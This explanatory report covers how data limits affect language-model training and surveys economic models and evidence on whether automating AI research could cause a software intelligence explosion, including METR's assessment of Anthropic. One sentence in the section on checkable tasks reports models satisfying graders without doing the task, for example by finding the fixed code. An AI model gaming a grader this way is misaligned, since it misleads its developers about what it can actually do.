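In 2025, diffusion language models seemed to offer a way around the shortage of training text. An ordinary language model predicts each token from those before it. A diffusion model learns to fill in tokens that are hidden at random, so it gets a different prediction task each time it trains on the same sentence.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that training on 100 million tokens reduced loss by 67% for diffusion models and 48% for ordinary ones. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage at a larger scale. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an ordinary one when trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes over the data. Adding random noise to the ordinary model's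 training improved its results but didn't close the gap.

The advantage now looks mostly like a result of weak regularization in the ordinary models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traced it mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and found that ordinary models could do as well with suitable regularization. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two kinds of model at 257 million parameters:

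| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the second row is roughly a tie. Hiding some of the input still helped ordinary models that already had strong weight decay, but only as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

Strong weight decay cut the penalty constant P in Lovelace and colleagues' law by about 70%. Under the law, a model trained this way can repeat its text roughly three times as often for the same penalty.

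### Model collapse

A model can produce unlimited text, but training on that text can cause model collapse. In 2024 Shumailov and others found that when each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output, quality degrades until the models are useless. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when no human data is added.

Suppose a model estimates an average from a batch of human data, with an error variance of v. If a second model estimates the average only from a batch of the same size generated by the first, its estimate contains the first model's error plus its own, for a total variance of 2v. After k such generations the variance is kv, which grows without limit.

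Now suppose each generation keeps all the earlier batches, including the human one. The newest batch is then only 1/k of the data, so its error counts for 1/k as much and adds just v/k² to the variance. The total is

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to other statistical models.

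Gerstgrasser and others concluded in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that adding synthetic data to real data avoids collapse instead of merely delaying it. Developers keep their old datasets, so this is closer to what they do than replacing real data with synthetic data.

Researchers still disagree about how much real data a developer needs. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term "model collapse", argues that people have mistaken a sufficient condition for avoiding collapse for a necessary one. Experiments also count against the 0.1% figure as a practical guide. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 study, a new model trained on a mixture of real text and another model's output outperformed the same-sized model that had produced the output.

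### How much human text rewriting replaces

Experiments with rewriting offer some evidence of how much human text a given amount of synthetic text can replace, which the theory of collapse doesn't establish. In these experiments, a model turns each human document into something like an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, so the new text stays tied to a human source.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again started with 200 million tokens of web text. They had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 32 versions of each document. Mixing these into the training data had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much human text, and the gain had levelled off by 32 versions per document. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the gain to 1.64×. Inserting generated reasoning between the parts of the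 original gave 1.80×.

The synthetic tokens were worth much less than human ones. The average rewrite had 708 tokens and the average original had 1,243, so 32 rewrites of each original supplied about 18 synthetic tokens for every human token. Together, those 18 tokens were worth about half a human token.

Llama 3.1 had trained on some 15 trillion tokens, so part of the gain may be knowledge that leaked from that much larger dataset. The researchers expect their results to hold without an outside model, partly because the synthetic text helped more capable student models more, but they lacked the resources to test this.

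Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested whether rewriting helps when the rewriter has no outside knowledge to pass on. They trained each rewriter on the same 5 billion tokens as the final model, with the same number of parameters and less compute. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, a mixture that included rewrites beat the best run on human text alone, so the rewriting itself must add something.

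In a second set of experiments, human text was plentiful and an outside model did the rewriting. Roberts and colleagues fitted a scaling law that includes the share of rewritten text and counts the compute used to produce it. Rewriting takes about 4 operations per parameter for each token (2 to read the original and 2 to write the new version), while training takes 6. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22, where the fitted curve levels off. The loss of the largest run was within 1.1% of the prediction.

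The best share of rewritten text depends heavily on the subject. For mathematics and code it reached 100%, probably because the outside rewriter had trained on better material in those subjects than the experiment's human text. For general text, training only on rewrites was worse than the 32% mixture.

Developers already rephrase training text at large scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025) lists xAI and the makers of Kimi among them, and reports that OpenAI described synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5. Today's leading models therefore include some of the gain from rephrasing, and adding all of it to a forecast of future progress would count that part twice.

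### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text to imitate. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, such as an instruction to fix a broken program and a set of tests that a correct repair will pass. The model attempts each task many times in an environment, which might be a folder of code or a copy of a shopping website.

For Epoch AI's January 2026 FAQ on these environments, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and the companies that supply them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to create. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. One supplier estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task, so training on that many would cost between $1.2 billion and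 $12 billion.

The supply of tasks is not fixed, because a developer can always pay for more. But a task is useful only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it, because the model learns by comparing its attempts. Several of the people interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70%. A model therefore needs harder tasks as it improves.

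The main bottleneck is quality. Models find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that contains the fix. Closing these loopholes takes many rounds of checking, and suppliers find it hard to manage enough experts while maintaining quality.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many tokens of text a task is worth. One supplier said that mathematics tasks, which are among the easiest to make, don't carry over well to other abilities. A million tasks could therefore be worth a lot of text for programming but very little for writing history essays. A forecast that counts only tokens leaves out the tasks.

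### What a run-out date means

With these methods available, a run-out date is roughly when developers can no longer collect much more text and have to get further gains by using more compute, rewriting existing text or buying tasks.

The methods whose benefit has been measured in equivalent tokens would only slightly delay the date when the stock of text runs out. If a method makes each token as useful as k tokens, and datasets would otherwise grow 2.4-fold a year, the delay is ln k/ln 2.4 years.

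| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding part of the input | 1.3× | 4 months |
| 32 rewrites per document | 1.48× | 5 months |
| Generated reasoning inserted in documents | 1.80× | 8 months |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.09× | 10 months |
| Strong weight decay, five models averaged | 3.75× | 18 months |

The gains from rewriting and ensembling add to each other, according to Kim and colleagues' 2026 study. Even if the two largest gains multiplied fully, to 6.75×, the delay would be just over two years. Repetition isn't in the table because the 2028 date already includes it.

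The larger gains may also come too late to help in 2028. At the forecast date, a compute-optimal model would have about 20 trillion parameters and roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens to learn from, or 0.2 parameters per token. Each model in the five-model ensemble had 7 parameters per token. Training five models at that ratio on 100 trillion tokens, with 16 passes per model, would take about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that size around 2032.

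## Models that tie innovation to research effort

Forecasts of training efficiency usually treat progress as a function of time or of the size of training runs, so they don't account for a sudden change in the amount of research, such as AI systems taking over most of it. Economists have a model that does, in which the rate of progress depends on the amount of research and on how hard the next improvement is to find.

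### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises tenfold, research productivity has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The density of transistors kept doubling about every two years, but this came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year over roughly four decades. They found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and data on individual firms. For the United States as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a summary that Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*. The country therefore has to double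 its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

The measure of effort is open to dispute. Bloom and colleagues measured effort for the whole economy by dividing total investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, and that spending on intellectual property may be a poor guide to the research that raises productivity. In narrower fields, it is hard to decide whose work counts. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, but they could not assemble a record of all the research that lowered it, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

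Output is also hard to measure. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Nobody observes it directly, and estimates of it depend on the model used. One set of estimates for China after 1978 shows productivity growing 3.6% a year, while another shows it barely growing.

Erdil and colleagues also found only weak evidence in the American data that research effort affects productivity. Effort and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for separating the effect of effort from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. A statistical test could not rule out that effort had no effect (p = 0.13). It would be odd to conclude that research is useless, but other evidence is needed to show that more researchers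 produced the growth.

### The idea production function

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces progress. Applied to training efficiency, it is

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the level of efficiency, E is the research effort at a given time and θ is a constant. (E and β have nothing to do with the same letters in the scaling law.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

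growth rate of A = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

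When A and E both grow at constant rates, the right-hand side has to stay constant. The fall in A^(−β) must then exactly offset the rise in E^λ, which requires

β × (growth of A) = λ × (growth of E)

The ratio of the two growth rates is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β = (growth of A)/(growth of E)

If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

In the American economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15%, so r is about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32. For chips, density rose about 35% a year in logarithmic terms and the number of researchers rose about 7%, so r is about 5. Research productivity fell in both cases, but each doubling of research effort brought more than ten times as many doublings of chip density as of the economy's productivity. Ideas can therefore be getting harder to find whether r is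 above or below 1.

### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or better ones that get twice as much done. Research effort is then proportional to A, and replacing E with A in the growth equation gives

growth rate of A = θ′·A^(λ−β)

where θ′ is a new constant. If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades. At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate.

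With r above 1, doubling times shrink so fast that the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Researchers call this accelerating growth a software intelligence explosion, because it needs no additional chips. Infinite growth can't happen in reality, so the equation must fail at some point, and the practical question is how far efficiency would rise before then.

Substituting A for E also involves an assumption about which kind of efficiency improves. If A measures how efficiently a developer can run a model, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the developer can run. If A measures training efficiency, the result holds only if the amount of research that AI systems do rises in proportion to their effective training compute, which nobody has established.

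### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, they measured efficiency from 255 records of playing strength between 2013 and 2024, and effort from the number of tests that developers ran each day. For the other four, they measured effort by counting the people who wrote research papers.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
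|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

(The chess interval comes from the published standard error of 0.15.)

Only the interval for satisfiability lies entirely above 1, and its data are especially thin. Erdil and colleagues assumed that the algorithms had doubled in efficiency every two years, based on a two-year doubling time for hardware and a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. In all four fields other than chess, they had only one average rate of progress. One data point cannot determine the equation's constants, so the results depend partly on the team's starting assumptions, which gave r a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.

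Chess has the best data and is the only field with a central estimate of r below 1. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, three times the estimate from the full statistical fit. The ratio equals r only if both quantities have grown steadily for long enough, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network.

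### The efficiency estimate decides the answer

Despite that warning, the simple ratio is useful for showing how much r depends on the measured rate of progress. Suppose research effort in AI has doubled every year. Then r is the number of times efficiency doubles each year. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles log₂ 3, or about 1.6, times, so r is about 1.6.

The last two columns of the table show what would happen if AI systems did all the research. They assume that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes three months.

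| Efficiency gain per year | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.7 | 1.39 | 17 years |
| 3× | 1.6 | 0.77 | 12 months |
| 10× | 3.3 | 0.62 | 8 months |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain, which would take a year or 17 years depending on which published rate is right. Gundlach's figure from the NanoGPT speedrun is 1.6×, and Ho's best guess for the whole field is 10×.

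Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that feedback between better AI and faster research could overcome diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson noted that existing estimates of r were probably too low because they used the older rate of progress, threefold a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho agreed that a higher rate would raise r several-fold.

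The estimate of research effort matters just as much. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill tried to measure it directly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two-thirds, its rough share of research spending, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency improving threefold a year,

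r = ln 3/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96

The threefold gain gives an r just under 1 if effort grew 3.2-fold, compared with 1.6 if effort doubled. With 3.2-fold growth in effort, r would be 2.0 for a tenfold gain and 0.4 for a 1.6-fold gain.

OpenAI also uses ideas from people it doesn't employ. For example, transformers rely on shortcuts between layers that came from work on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. But nobody knows how much compute academics have used over the years, or how much of their work was useful to the companies.

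### Whether labour can replace compute

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If chips are fixed while the number of AI researchers soars, most of them may end up waiting for a turn. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined this by splitting research effort into experiment compute K and labour L:

E = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

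The constant γ sets the relative weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of compute, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If it is below 1, extra labour soon adds almost nothing without extra compute.

| Value of σ | What a software explosion requires when compute is fixed |
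|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share above 1 |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own.

To estimate σ, they looked at how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2% rise in compute per employee, σ is 2. Their estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold.

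They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, because a useful experiment may have to grow as leading models do. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, because the experiments have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. Developers nevertheless kept shifting their spending towards compute, which suggests that staff are a poor substitute for experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

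The data are too weak to choose between these results. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the same training figures appear on both sides of the equation for large experiments, and the estimate of σ from that equation depends only on how staff numbers changed with prices. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the one-third share has changed.

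A value of σ below 1 limits the speed-up from extra labour, but the speed-up could still be very large. With equal weights on compute and labour, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This limit is twofold at a σ of 0.5 and about 30-fold at 0.83, as *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also calculates for the higher value.

Ho and Whitfill also worked out the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, fixing the number of chips reduces the effective r to a third of its estimated value, which puts all their estimates below 1. In the worked example, an r of 3.3 would become 1.1, so the tenfold rate would still be just enough for an explosion, but the threefold rate clearly would not.

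Training compute may be a separate bottleneck. If much of the measured efficiency growth came from scale-dependent gains, as the ablation experiments suggest, an estimate of r that attributes all of that growth to research is too high. Ho considers this a reason to doubt the explosion, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains within one year of automating research at about 15%. The argument is weaker for gains from better data, because AI systems might be able to build better training tasks without larger training runs. To allow for bottlenecks, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds data, the compute used in experiments and the compute used to run AI researchers as inputs to its model.

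### Dividing research among many workers

The idea production function has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough AI researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of efficiency limits how much extra research can achieve. A simple version is

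dA/dt = θ·(A^ρ + R^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

where R is research input. If R is small compared with A, progress is close to θR, so doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If R is enormous, the R^ρ term vanishes and progress approaches θA. Efficiency then grows exponentially at the rate θ, however many more researchers join. In this version automation could speed progress up greatly, but it could not make each doubling faster than the last without end.

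Past data provide little evidence about where that ceiling lies, since no field has ever multiplied its researchers a thousandfold in a year. Jones's original equation described whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, so applying it to an intelligence explosion means extrapolating far beyond those growth rates. The equation also counts researchers without accounting for their ability, even though one exceptional researcher might contribute more than a hundred average ones and a million copies of GPT-2 would contribute nothing to AI research.

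### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill concluded that further analysis of historical data would add little, and argued for experiments. One such experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improves training efficiency. Random assignment would avoid the selection bias in historical data, so the experiment would come much closer to measuring σ than company accounts can.

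They also proposed testing how often techniques that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, researchers can test ideas in small runs, and compute is less of a bottleneck. Their third proposal was to measure how much progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han have since done for small models. Checking whether a technique works at the frontier is difficult because it takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

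### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough research work for outsiders to look for an effect on the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

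The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

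METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the assessment's further cautions that the index may overstate the overall improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

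If the estimate is right, efficiency growth must have risen by much more than a factor of two. Suppose Anthropic's compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and its efficiency threefold, for a combined 13.5-fold. If ability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace requires effective compute to grow 13.5², or 182-fold, a year. With compute still growing 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to improve about 40-fold a year. If the pace rose only 1.4-fold, the lower estimate, efficiency would have to improve about 8.5-fold a year. The 40-fold figure is near the top of Ho's range for the whole field, which is a reason to take the lower estimate seriously too.

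Even a well-established doubling would not show that r is above 1, because AI assistants that make every researcher more productive raise research effort, which speeds up progress whatever r is. If r is below 1, the speed-up fades as ideas get harder to find. If r is above 1, it keeps growing after research is fully automated. Distinguishing these cases takes several years of measurements, ideally with staff and chips held constant, but AI companies have been nearly doubling their staff every year. Anthropic's researchers were also still directing the work and mostly using AI as an assistant.

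Employees' own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double the figure from a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, the overall speed-up could still be much smaller. If labour has a weight of one-third and compute is fixed, 12 times the labour makes research only 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times as fast.

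METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Readers can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR's willingness to contradict the company adds some credibility. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

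The result also surprised some close observers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Tests of fully automated research

The threshold at r = 1 concerns AI systems that do all the research themselves, and models have done much worse in direct tests of that ability. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model using feedback from its own mistakes. Recent frontier models had thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time for experiments, but their best result was 15% of the human technique's performance gain.

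This is one technique, and a model might do better on another. The average human project would also fall short of a paper that researchers chose because it succeeded. But a second test had a similar outcome. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to work on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. They may have been harsh, because they knew the questions well and had answered them differently.

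The two agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were much worse at deciding which hypothesis was worth a week of compute and at noticing when an approach had failed, and both stopped with more than half their budget unspent. Skill at these two tasks would let labour replace compute, because researchers who choose experiments well need fewer of them. A million agents that choose badly would need far more chips to make the same progress.
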